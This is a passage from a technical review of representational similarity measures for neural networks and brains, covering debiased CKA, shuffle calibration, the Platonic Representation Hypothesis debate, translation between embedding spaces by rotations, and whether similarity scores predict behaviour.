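The first term multiplies the tables entry by entry, and the other two centre them without using the diagonal. Debiased CKA is h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) h(L, L)). It averages zero when inputs are paired at random, so it can be negative. Shi and colleagues' formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.014 with 100 inputs, so even modest agreement is easy to detect.

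The correction matters most when researchers compare networks with brains, because these comparisons often involve far more units or voxels than images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compared two image networks with two kinds of human brain recording. With ordinary CKA, many layers looked about equally similar to the brain, but debiased CKA showed this was an error.

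Debiasing a similarity score for a limited set of inputs can make it too low when researchers record only some of the neurons. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, the usual debiased score can be arbitrarily low even for two populations whose full codes match perfectly, and the error grows with the dimensionality of the code. The paper's correction handles both missing neurons and missing inputs.

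### Held-out inputs and shuffled pairings

The most direct remedy for any method that fits a map is to fit it on some inputs and score it on others. On new inputs, the 21 perfect correlations between the random networks would drop to an average of zero. But the split has to keep related rows together. If moments from one reach fall on both sides, the test moments are nearly copies of the ones used for fitting. Held-out scores can also be too low, because a map fitted to few inputs is imprecise even when the two systems match.

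Shuffling works for any score, including those that involve no map. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger and colleagues describe a general procedure. The analyst shuffles the rows of one table, so that each input's responses in one system sit opposite another input's responses in the other, and recomputes the score from scratch. Shuffling keeps each system's dimensionality and variance and destroys only the pairing. After a few hundred shuffles, the analyst takes a threshold τ that only 5 per cent of the scores exceed and converts the observed score s, which can't exceed 1, into

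(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.21 if the threshold is 0.62, and 0.66 if the threshold is 0.11.

The guarantee that unrelated systems will rarely score above zero holds only if the rows are interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues caution that clustered samples must be shuffled in ways that preserve the clusters. For neural recordings, this means shuffling whole trials or shifting one recording in time, which preserves its smoothness. Shuffling also tests only whether the systems are related at all. Recordings from two monkeys reaching for the same targets would pass this test even if their codes shared little beyond the layout of the targets.

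### Noise ceilings, and alignment that creates agreement

A low score may mean only that the data are noisy. If two recordings of the same animal agree at 0.6, a second animal with an identical code and equally noisy recordings would also score about 0.6. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, from repeated trials or from a group of subjects. Whether a score close to the ceiling is good evidence of a shared code depends on what the alignment can change.

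In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) analysed scalp recordings of brain activity from people imagining moving their hands, feet or tongue. They summarised each trial by a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the signals at eight electrodes varied together. They then recentred each person's data with a linear map that turns that person's average covariance matrix into the identity matrix, a common way to help a decoder work on a new person.

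Before recentring, a classifier correctly identified which of 19 people had produced a trial 96 per cent of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy was 5 per cent, which is chance. Recentring did not change the distances between a person's responses to the different imagined movements, apart from rounding error, so the agreement between people on those distances stayed at 0.18, below a noise ceiling of 0.42.

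Notaro and colleagues measured the distance between covariance matrices in a way that is unaffected by applying the same invertible linear map to both. Recentring is such a map, so the distances had to stay the same, and unchanged agreement on this measure doesn't show whether an alignment worked. Recentring did improve decoding. On a public data set with four movements, one decoder's accuracy on new people rose from 32 to 45 per cent, where chance is 25 per cent. A shared decoder depends on where each person's data lie, and recentring moves everyone's data to the same place. Better decoding across people is therefore not evidence that the movements are arranged more similarly in their brains.

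A different problem with more flexible alignment is that it can inflate measured agreement. Notaro and colleagues generated data for 12 artificial subjects whose responses to six conditions had a true agreement of 0.30. They trained a small network on the pooled data and measured agreement in its last hidden layer on held-out trials. The measured agreement was already too high, at 0.46, perhaps because the network had learned the same six labels for every subject. Applying a map that matched each subject's covariance to a common reference raised it to 0.84. When the subjects did share one arrangement, the same map raised measured agreement from 0.69 to 0.95, which was close to the true value. A measured agreement of 0.84 could therefore come from subjects who share a great deal or from subjects who share little.

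Checking the noise ceiling would not have exposed the problem. The map raised the ceiling from 0.63 to 0.90 and shrank the gap between agreement and ceiling from 0.17 to 0.06, which would normally look like success. The gap also shrank in another experiment, where Notaro and colleagues used the real recordings to train a network to make people's representations more similar, but only because the ceiling fell faster than the agreement. They recommend reporting the agreement, the ceiling and the gap together. Testing an alignment method on data with a known answer, like their artificial subjects, is probably the better safeguard, because it shows whether the method can create agreement.

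### Searching for the best layer

Researchers who compare two deep networks often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. A network with 12 layers and one with 24 make 288 pairs. If chance scores for those pairs were independent and followed a normal distribution, the highest would be nearly three standard deviations above the average. The real gap is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still grows with depth.

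Gröger and colleagues correct for the search by repeating it on shuffled data. They apply each shuffle to all the layers of one network at once, compare every pair of layers again and keep the highest score. They then set the threshold from these shuffled maxima. In tests with random numbers, uncorrected maxima rose as the networks got deeper. Correcting the maximum itself removed this inflation, but correcting each pair separately before taking the maximum left some of it.

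Larger models tend to have more layers and wider ones. Wider layers raise the score that each pair of layers would get by chance, and more layers give more pairs to search, so raw scores can rise with model size even if the models are not becoming more alike.

### Whether larger models converge on one representation

This problem affects the best-known claim about similarity between AI models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that vision and language models measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways as the models grow. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

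"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" drew its main evidence from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, it compared the ten images a vision model rated most similar to the image with the ten captions a language model rated most similar to the caption. The score, called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. The paper reported the score for whichever pair of layers gave the highest value. Better language models overlapped more with vision models.

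The scores are low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a neighbour overlap of 0.135 on the same data for one typical pair of models. About 1.4 of every ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 of every ten by chance. Koepke and colleagues also point out that Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA before turning to neighbour overlap. Choosing among measures is another kind of search, and calibrating the chosen measure doesn't correct for it.

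Gröger and colleagues recalibrated the comparison for all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The widest representations had eight times as many dimensions as inputs, so CKA scores could be high by chance. For each measure, the table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
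|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The neighbour overlap expected by chance depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of inputs, so it does not favour wide models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

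*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which connects all 1,024 inputs using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, this overlap also tended to rise with model size, and it was significant for all 204 pairs.

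You et al. then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. With a lenient penalty, the tree score kept 83 per cent of its original value, and with a much stricter one it kept 5.5 per cent. Neighbour overlap fell almost as much. The penalty can only lower a score, so some fall was inevitable. Both measures also rose less steeply with model size as the penalty became stricter, which is better evidence. They conclude that relations between inputs converge both locally and globally, but distances converge much less.

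The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it would create a loop, and removing a longer link from the loop would make the tree shorter. They found that about 88 per cent of the shared links were these nearest-neighbour links, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score. The other links overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but they could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

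They also question whether Gröger and colleagues' calibration should count against global convergence. The highest shuffled score comes from the layers with the highest participation ratios, which may not be the ones with the highest real score. Suppose the best real score is 0.50, from a pair of layers with a chance level of 0.05, while another pair has a chance level of 0.40. The threshold will be about 0.40, and the calibrated score will be 0.17. If the analyst had chosen the best pair in advance and calibrated it alone, the score would have been about 0.47. The procedure is still a valid test of whether the models are related, but it can distort comparisons between models of different sizes.

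In four families of language models, Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models, again using the best pair of layers.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, the one family in which the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The samples are small, with only three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA.

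The trends also depend on clipping extreme activations, which Huh and colleagues did before comparing models. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the network were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Neighbour overlap had survived every other correction, so this reversal is a reason for caution about the Aristotelian hypothesis as well as the Platonic one.

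With only 1,024 inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbours may also be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when they instead set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore seem to agree on broad categories but disagree on finer distinctions. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the fall.

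Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast when they increased a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384 and kept the number of neighbours at ten. The typical neighbour overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap between copies of one Pythia model trained from different random seeds hardly changed. Weak agreement between vision and language models therefore does not imply weak agreement between two networks of the same kind.

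Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pairs. It did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than guessing the newer models' average. It partly continued on two older language benchmarks. The researchers varied only the language models and compared them with one family of vision models, so convergence might still continue if both kinds of model improved together.

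## Whether a fitted map carries function from one model to another

The choice of measure, the number of inputs and the clipping of extreme values can each change whether two models look alike, so researchers also use a test that doesn't depend on a similarity score. They fit a map from one model to another on some inputs, apply it on other inputs, and check whether the second model can use the result. The decoders that ran on a second monkey's brain activity passed a test of this kind.

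### From word embeddings to stitched networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) traces the idea to machine translation. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues fitted a linear map from the word embeddings of one language to those of another. Two years later, Xing and colleagues scaled the embeddings to equal length and restricted the map to rotations. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* that this restriction usually made the translations more accurate. By 2018, Conneau and colleagues could align two languages without a bilingual dictionary.

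In model stitching, researchers run an image through the early layers of one network, pass the result through a linear layer, and feed it into the later layers of another. If the combined network classifies images nearly as well as the originals did, the later layers can evidently use the other network's code. Csiszárik and colleagues joined networks with linear maps in *Similarity and matching of neural network representations* (2021). A general linear map can stretch as well as rotate, so success with one supports the broad invariance of CCA rather than the narrower invariance of Procrustes analysis. If researchers train the linear layer on the classification task itself, it may learn to produce whatever input makes the later layers answer correctly, even if that input looks nothing like their usual one. A map gives better evidence if it is fitted only to match the two networks' activity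 and then tested on a task not used in the fitting.

Another approach, relative representations, needs no fitted map. As Dar (2025) explains in *mini-vec2vec*, researchers choose a set of shared inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor. A rotation doesn't change these similarities, so if two models differ only by a rotation, each input gets the same description in both. A classifier trained on one model's descriptions can then run on the other's. Maiorca's thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), brings together fourteen papers on such methods and distinguishes this approach from latent-space translation, which maps one model's space directly onto the other's.

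### Alignment without paired examples

All of these methods for networks need some inputs that both models have processed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that needs no shared inputs. It translates between text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one list of numbers. The researchers fitted it using a million passages for one model and a different million for the other, with no passage in both sets.

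vec2vec is a neural network that translates in both directions through a shared intermediate space. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, which pushes the translator towards output they can't distinguish. That pressure alone would allow it to turn a passage about cats into a convincing embedding of a passage about taxes. Jha and colleagues therefore also penalised translations that changed the similarities between passages, or that didn't return to their starting point when translated back.

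Vec2vec was tested by translating the embeddings of 65,536 passages in batches of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if the nearest genuine embedding from the same batch in the other model belonged to the same passage. Across 20 directions between five models, 82 to 100 per cent of translations were correct. Six of those directions don't test the method, because they connect GTE, Stella and E5, whose embeddings matched correctly at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. All three models build on BERT, so their units probably started out matched, as they do in two fine-tuned copies of one network. The other 14 directions are much better evidence, because matching without translation failed almost completely and vec2vec still reached at least 82 per cent.

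The translations were less accurate on unfamiliar text. Accuracy for GTR-to-E5 translations fell from 84 per cent on passages like those used in training to 1 per cent on medical records, but the average cosine similarity between translated and correct embeddings fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Cosine similarity is a poor guide here because E5 seems to place most passages close together. Another method that matched almost no passages correctly between these two models also averaged 0.83.

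Dar replaced the neural network with a linear map that is nearly a rotation. The method groups each model's embeddings into clusters and pairs the clusters across models by comparing how similar they are to one another within each model. The centres of the paired clusters serve as anchors. Each embedding in one space gets a rough partner, the average of the embeddings in the other space whose similarities to the anchors best match its own. Procrustes analysis fits a rotation to these pairs, and the method repeats the pairing and fitting to refine the map. The final map is not exactly a rotation because Dar averages successive rotations. The method used 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, ran on an ordinary processor and did as well as vec2vec or better.

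This is strong evidence that the models share much of their geometry. A map fitted to paired examples can reflect chance agreement between the pairs, but this one was fitted without any correct pairs. The models did share a language and a source of text, though, and the method depends on this because the clusters in one set of embeddings must have counterparts in the other.

### Translation between single-language models

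Zhou and colleagues asked whether language models trained on different languages also differ by little more than a rotation. They used Goldfish, a family of small models, each trained on a single language. In their main tests, they compared all 36 pairs of models from nine languages. These models had the same architecture, with 12 layers of 768 units, and similar amounts of training text, but they shared no text or vocabulary. English made up at most 0.1 per cent of the other languages' training text, too little to explain the results.

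For each pair, Zhou and colleagues collected about 5,000 sentences with their translations. They represented each sentence by a weighted average of a layer's activity over its words and fitted maps on 80 per cent of the sentences. They tested the maps on the rest by looking for each sentence's translation among the other model's test sentences or, in a harder version, among all its sentences. The table gives averages for the last layer.

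| Map | Translations found, % | Harder version, % | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.0 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7 | 77.5 | 0.689 |
| Linear map with a shift | 81.4 | 66.3 | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9 | 64.3 | 0.456 |

Of the three fitted maps, the rotation found the most translations but had the largest error. To see how this can happen, suppose that, along some direction, both models' responses have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6. Using one model's response to predict the other's gives a mean squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.80. Multiplying the response by 0.6 first lowers the error to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, the lowest that any linear prediction can reach. A flexible map shrinks each direction in this way, and shrinks the least predictable directions most. That lowers the error but changes the angles between sentences, and finding a translation depends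 on those angles. Zhou and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

Even in the eighth layer, where the rotation worked especially well, it left about 62 to 86 per cent of the target's total sum of squares unexplained for four pairs of languages. Roughly 90 per cent of the squared error lay outside the target's ten strongest directions, and about 70 per cent outside the strongest 50. Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors in these weaker directions may do little harm because the model may not use them. They didn't test this, and a direction with little variance can still affect a model's output.

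They tested whether a receiving model could use the rotated activity. They gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its activity at the word "France". Then they gave the German model the same kind of prompt about another country. At that country's name, they replaced the German model's activity with the rotated English activity, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. If the rotation carries the meaning of "France", the German model should become more likely to answer "Paris". They had fitted the rotation on whole sentences and didn't refit it for this task.

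Rotated activity from the English model raised the probability of that model's answer in 85 per cent of cases for German and in at least 66 per cent for each of four other languages. The receiving model's own activity for the other country raised it in 76 to 98 per cent of cases. Random activity with the same mean and covariance raised it in about half, and unrotated English activity in fewer than half. Between English and German, rotated activity did better than random activity for all seven kinds of fact tested, although three of the sets were too small to be conclusive.

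Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's prediction, which is more than they measured. By their measure, a rise in probability from one in a million to two in a million would count as a success. They rejected the unconstrained linear map because it often raised the probability of the original capital more than that of the new one, but they don't report the rotation's results on this stricter test. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to give good results, though this made only a modest difference for German, where the figure was 80 per cent with the starting layer fixed.

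The evidence for transfer comes only from models that share one architecture. Zhou and colleagues also compared five larger single-language models from different research groups and found an average CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences, but they fitted no rotation between those models.

### From images to text

Translations of a sentence are the same kind of input, but Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested a rotation on a different kind of input from the one it was fitted on. They studied models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which have one encoder for images and another for text. Contrastive training matches each image with its caption, but images and texts still end up in separate regions of the space, so a map that works for images might not work for text.

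A map fitted only to two models' image embeddings may also align their text embeddings. Let f(x) and g(y) be one model's embeddings of image x and text y, and let f̃(x) and g̃(y) be the other's. Suppose the models agree on every dot product between an image and a text, so that f(x)·g(y) = f̃(x)·g̃(y). If the texts are varied enough, it follows that f̃(x) = A f(x) for some linear map A. All the embeddings have length 1, so A preserves the length of every image embedding, and if the images are also varied enough, A must be a rotation. Substituting this into the dot-product equation gives g̃(y) = A g(y), at least when the models have the same number of dimensions, so the rotation that aligns the images also aligns the texts.

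If the embeddings could have any length, and A were the map for images, the map for texts would have to be the inverse transpose of A. For example, if A doubled image embeddings along some direction, the text map would have to halve text embeddings along it to keep the dot products the same. Rotations are the only linear maps that equal their own inverse transpose, which helps explain why a more flexible map fitted on images can do badly on text.

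Gupta and colleagues used photographs to fit a rotation between the models in each of three pairs, which differed in training data, design or both. On pictures of cats and dogs, the average cosine similarity between paired models' embeddings of the same image rose from near zero to between about 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation sharply raised the similarity between their embeddings of text. Photographs of 10 to 15 of the 37 breeds were enough to fit the rotation, and one fitted on pets also worked for a collection of everyday objects.

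They also compared the rotation with a general linear map and a small neural network. The flexible maps matched images more closely, but the rotation gave better classification. One of the classification tests is almost uninformative about transfer, because it rotates both the images and the texts of one model and matches them with each other. Rotating both leaves their dot products unchanged, so a random rotation would do almost as well. Matching the rotated texts with the other model's own images does test transfer, and the rotation also did better there. The evidence on text similarity is less clear, since the rotation does better in the main text but the flexible maps do better in an appendix.

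The rotation didn't align the average positions of the embeddings, so Gupta and colleagues subtracted one model's average image or text embedding and added the other's. They therefore used some text from both models, although not to fit the rotation. Skipping this step lowered the cosine similarities considerably but hardly affected classification. A rotation fitted on text transferred less well to images than one fitted on images did to text, perhaps because a few written prompts per category constrain the map less than many photographs do.

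One pair consisted of OpenAI's CLIP and a model of the same design trained on LAION-400M, a public data set. These models are less independent than they look, because the makers of LAION-400M used OpenAI's CLIP to discard images that didn't match their captions. The proof that two models should agree on their dot products assumes that the makers of each data set select images and texts independently of each other, and this filtering breaks that assumption. The other pairs, which compare CLIP with SigLIP and FLAVA, are better evidence of agreement between separately developed models. Transfer was strongest between two OpenAI models that probably learned from the same data.

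### Moving directions of influence

The studies so far map activations, which describe how a model responds to an input. Murphy and Brostow instead map directions of influence on the output, which describe how a small change to a layer's activity would affect that output.

The table that Murphy and Brostow align has one row per word, and each row is the word's steering vector, not the activity that the word evokes. To derive this vector, suppose we add a small vector δ to the activity in some layer of a language model. The final layer then changes by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian averaged over many texts. The output layer scores each word with its own vector u, so the word's score changes by about u·(Jδ), which equals (Jᵀu)·δ. For a given size of δ, the score rises most when δ points along v = Jᵀu, which is the steering vector.

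If we multiply a layer's activations by a matrix M and adjust the next layer to compensate, the steering vectors are multiplied by the inverse transpose of M. So, as with images and text, the same map works for both activations and steering vectors only if it is a rotation, apart from overall scale.

The main experiment used 17 language models from five families, in 56 directed pairs between families. The families split text into tokens differently, so Murphy and Brostow chose from 13,369 English words that are single tokens in all of them. They fitted a rotation on the steering vectors of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. They added each rotated vector to the receiving model's activity and recorded how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. For example, steering towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".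 Then they correlated these changes with those produced by the receiving model's own vector for the same word.

With the rotation, the rank correlation was 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 in a late layer. With the best-fitting linear map, the values were 0.85 and 0.78. The rotation's correlations were therefore about 92 per cent of the linear map's, but it steered the model just as strongly. In the late layer, both maps raised the log-probability of the intended word by 17.6, compared with 17.3 for the receiving model's own vector. A rotation fitted on shuffled words produced no correlation.

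Some of this agreement comes from the output layers alone. A linear map between the output vectors u, which ignores every layer in between, reached 0.68, so the steering vectors add little in the late layer. They add more a fifth to a third of the way through the network, where the map between output vectors fell below 0.5 and a linear map between steering vectors stayed above 0.8.

The side effects of a transferred vector also depend largely on the receiving model. When two models from different families each used their own vector for a word, the side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. The higher correlations for transferred vectors compare two effects within one model. Once a rotated vector lands near the receiving model's own direction for "dog", the later layers produce that model's usual side effects. Successful transfer therefore shows that the two models have corresponding directions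 for "dog", but not that those directions have the same effects in both models.

Murphy and Brostow then moved steering vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, and SDXL, which draws pictures from written prompts. They also moved vectors in both directions between 23 language models and 19 image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

| Receiving system | What was measured | Rotation | Best linear map | Own vector |
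|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | New object named, % | 87 | 84 | 99 |
| SDXL | New object drawn, % | 55 | 66 | 89 |
| Image classifiers | Rise in target's log-odds | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Language models, from image classifiers | Rise in target's log-odds | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

In one test, Qwen3-VL received two photographs of dogs side by side, with a rotated vector for another object, such as an elephant, added to one half of the image. The model reported the new object only in that half 92 per cent of the time, which makes it unlikely that the vector simply forced a word into the answer. But Qwen3-VL and the part of SDXL that interprets prompts had both learned from images paired with text, so their agreement with language models is less surprising.

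The rotation carried much less function in the image classifiers, which are the harder case. It achieved about 85 per cent of the linear map's effect, but only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving system's own vectors. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories, so the vectors mostly carried a general kind of object rather than a specific one. The classifiers never saw text, but their 1,000 categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, so they shared a human way of dividing up the world with the language models. The method also failed for some image encoders that had learned without labels. After the researchers added a linear classifier to these encoders, their steering vectors agreed with those of language models less than when the encoders' layers were random.

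A rotation can carry more than the meanings of single words. In another test, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation to activations from isolated words, then used it to move directions for seven behavioural traits between chat models. On average, the transferred directions had 57 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

### Why a rotation is often almost enough

Murphy and Brostow show that in most current language models, a layer can't undo every linear map applied to its input, because the model rescales its activity to a fixed length before each layer receives it. The argument for counting any linear map as a match, that the next layer can undo it, therefore fails for these models. Suppose a layer has two units, and we double the first. After rescaling to length 1, the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are unchanged, so a linear map that restores both must leave every pattern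 unchanged. But the pattern (1, 1), which used to become (0.71, 0.71), now becomes (0.89, 0.45), so no linear map can restore all three. The next layer can still undo a rotation, because a rotation doesn't change lengths.

This gives the angles in such a model a definite meaning, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture, in line with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models of the same world learn the same relations between concepts. If these relations all matched exactly, the models could differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. The match is far from exact, as the Procrustes similarity between language models' steering vectors was 0.77 in late layers, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words.

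A shortage of data can also make a rotation look better than it is. Fitting a general linear map from few examples requires a strong penalty on large weights. As the penalty grows, the map approaches a scaled copy of the cross-product matrix from which Procrustes analysis computes its rotation. For the image classifiers, the researchers had fewer than 600 category names for fitting, and for transfer into language models they used a penalty that brought the map close to this limit. So the rotation's 85 per cent partly reflects how little a more flexible map could learn from so few examples.

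A linear map did clearly better than a rotation between language models and in SDXL, so Murphy and Brostow tested what it added in those cases. They whitened each model's steering vectors, fitted a rotation, and then restored the variances of the receiving model. This map can stretch directions, but the amount of stretching comes from each model's own data instead of being fitted to the pair. Between language models, it raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.84 halfway through the network, compared with 0.85 for the linear map, and from 0.72 to 0.77 in the late layer, compared with 0.78. In SDXL, it closed about half the gap between the rotation and the linear map. Most of what the rotation missed between language models was therefore a difference in how strongly each model uses its directions. Networks X and C in the worked example differ in this way.

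## Whether equal scores mean equal behaviour and equal mechanism

A transfer test shows directly whether one model can use another's code, but most papers report only a similarity score. Readers may take a high score to mean that two systems behave alike, or even that they work the same way internally. Researchers have checked both inferences by comparing scores with the networks' behaviour and with how their units are organised.

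### Changing the seed and deleting information

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, reasoned that a good measure should be sensitive only to changes that affect what a network can do. They began with two informal checks on BERT. Copies trained from different random seeds behave similarly, so matching layers in two copies should be close under the measure. Deleting enough of a layer's principal components destroys information, so the damaged layer should be far from the original.

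Projection-weighted CCA failed the seed check because it placed layer 7 of one copy further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than either was to layers three steps away in the same network. By Procrustes distance, this was true only for layers four or five steps away.

For the deletion check, Ding and colleagues removed components from BERT's last layer, weakest first, until the layer differed from the original as much as a copy trained from another seed did. They trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Its accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletion, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

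| Measure | Components deleted by that point, % | Classifier accuracy by then, % |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55 | 75 |
| Procrustes | 85 | 70 |
| CKA | 97 | 63 |

CKA's poor result follows from how it is calculated. Suppose a layer has one direction with a sum of squares of 100 and a hundred weaker directions with a sum of squares of 1 each. Deleting the weak directions removes half the variance, yet CKA between the original and reduced layers is 0.995, while the Procrustes cosine falls to 0.71. CCA can make the opposite error by giving weak directions too much weight, and Ding and colleagues suspect that changing the seed mostly alters those directions.

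Both checks rest on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues then used measured accuracy. From a set of layers or networks, they took the most accurate as a reference and correlated each member's distance from it with the difference in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
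| BERT's seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT's seed and layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT's seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT's fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
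| Image classifier's seed and layer | Photographs in 100 categories | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image classifier's seed | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The last column has gaps because the image layers had more units than there were inputs. The main argument for Procrustes distance is that it was never far behind the best measure. Its lead is small, though, with an average correlation of 0.58 over the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA.

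A hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned from the same starting point with different seeds, did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Distances between the copies' representations, computed from ordinary sentences, partly predicted those differences in accuracy. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that had looked like a fault therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

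### Why the rankings disagree

Two networks can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) therefore tested similarity measures against whole patterns of decisions in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They trained linear classifiers on the representations of 19 image models, some with random weights, for 20 data sets. They measured how closely the classifiers' outputs and errors agreed for each pair of models, then correlated this agreement with each measure's similarity scores. The correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear prediction and 0.22 for CCA.

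The untrained models probably account for much of this spread. Behaviour clearly separated trained from untrained models. Procrustes scores did too, by 3.7 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.6 for CCA and linear prediction. A flexible linear map can predict an untrained network's activity from a trained network's, so the two score as similar under linear prediction. Soft matching was best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, whose behaviour hardly differed. CCA may also have done worse because there were too few images for the number of units, since the layer that Bo and colleagues compared has 4,096 units in AlexNet, one of their models.

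Telling a trained network from a random one is a low bar. *ReSi* sets harder tests, in which 24 measures compare networks that process images, text or graphs. In two of its six tests, the networks differ only in their seed, and a measure has to track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others require it to separate groups of networks that had different training:

- true or random labels
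- inputs with or without an added feature that gives away the answer
- more or less heavily altered inputs

The sixth test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Nearest-neighbour overlap did best for images. Procrustes with tables scaled to unit size was consistently in the top half. The CCA measures generally did worse than those based on alignment, tables of similarities or neighbours.

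Preprocessing mattered as much as the choice of method. In one language example, the task was to group BERT models by how many of their training labels were random. Procrustes scored 0.49 out of 1 when the analysts scaled the tables to unit size and 0.86 when they didn't, so the overall size of the activity evidently reflected memorisation. In a graph example, the same scaling raised the correlation with differences in predictions from −0.18 to 0.63.

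The rankings disagree mostly because the studies vary different things. When networks or layers differ a lot, as trained and untrained models do, both Procrustes and CKA track behaviour fairly well. CKA does worse than Procrustes when the important difference lies in directions with little variance. When only the seed differs, no measure is reliable. In the three examples that *ReSi* reports in detail, one network for each kind of data, no measure's correlation with differences in accuracy exceeded 0.42. A high score between two networks of the same design is therefore poor evidence that they will fail on the same unusual inputs.

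### Changing the score but not the behaviour

A score can also change greatly when behaviour doesn't. Suppose network X in the worked example gains a third unit, which responds with 0 to inputs 1 and 2 and with 10 to inputs 3 and 4. If the next layer gives this unit a weight of zero, the network's output doesn't change. But CKA between the original and enlarged codes is only 0.08, and the Procrustes cosine is 0.30, because the new unit accounts for most of the variance.

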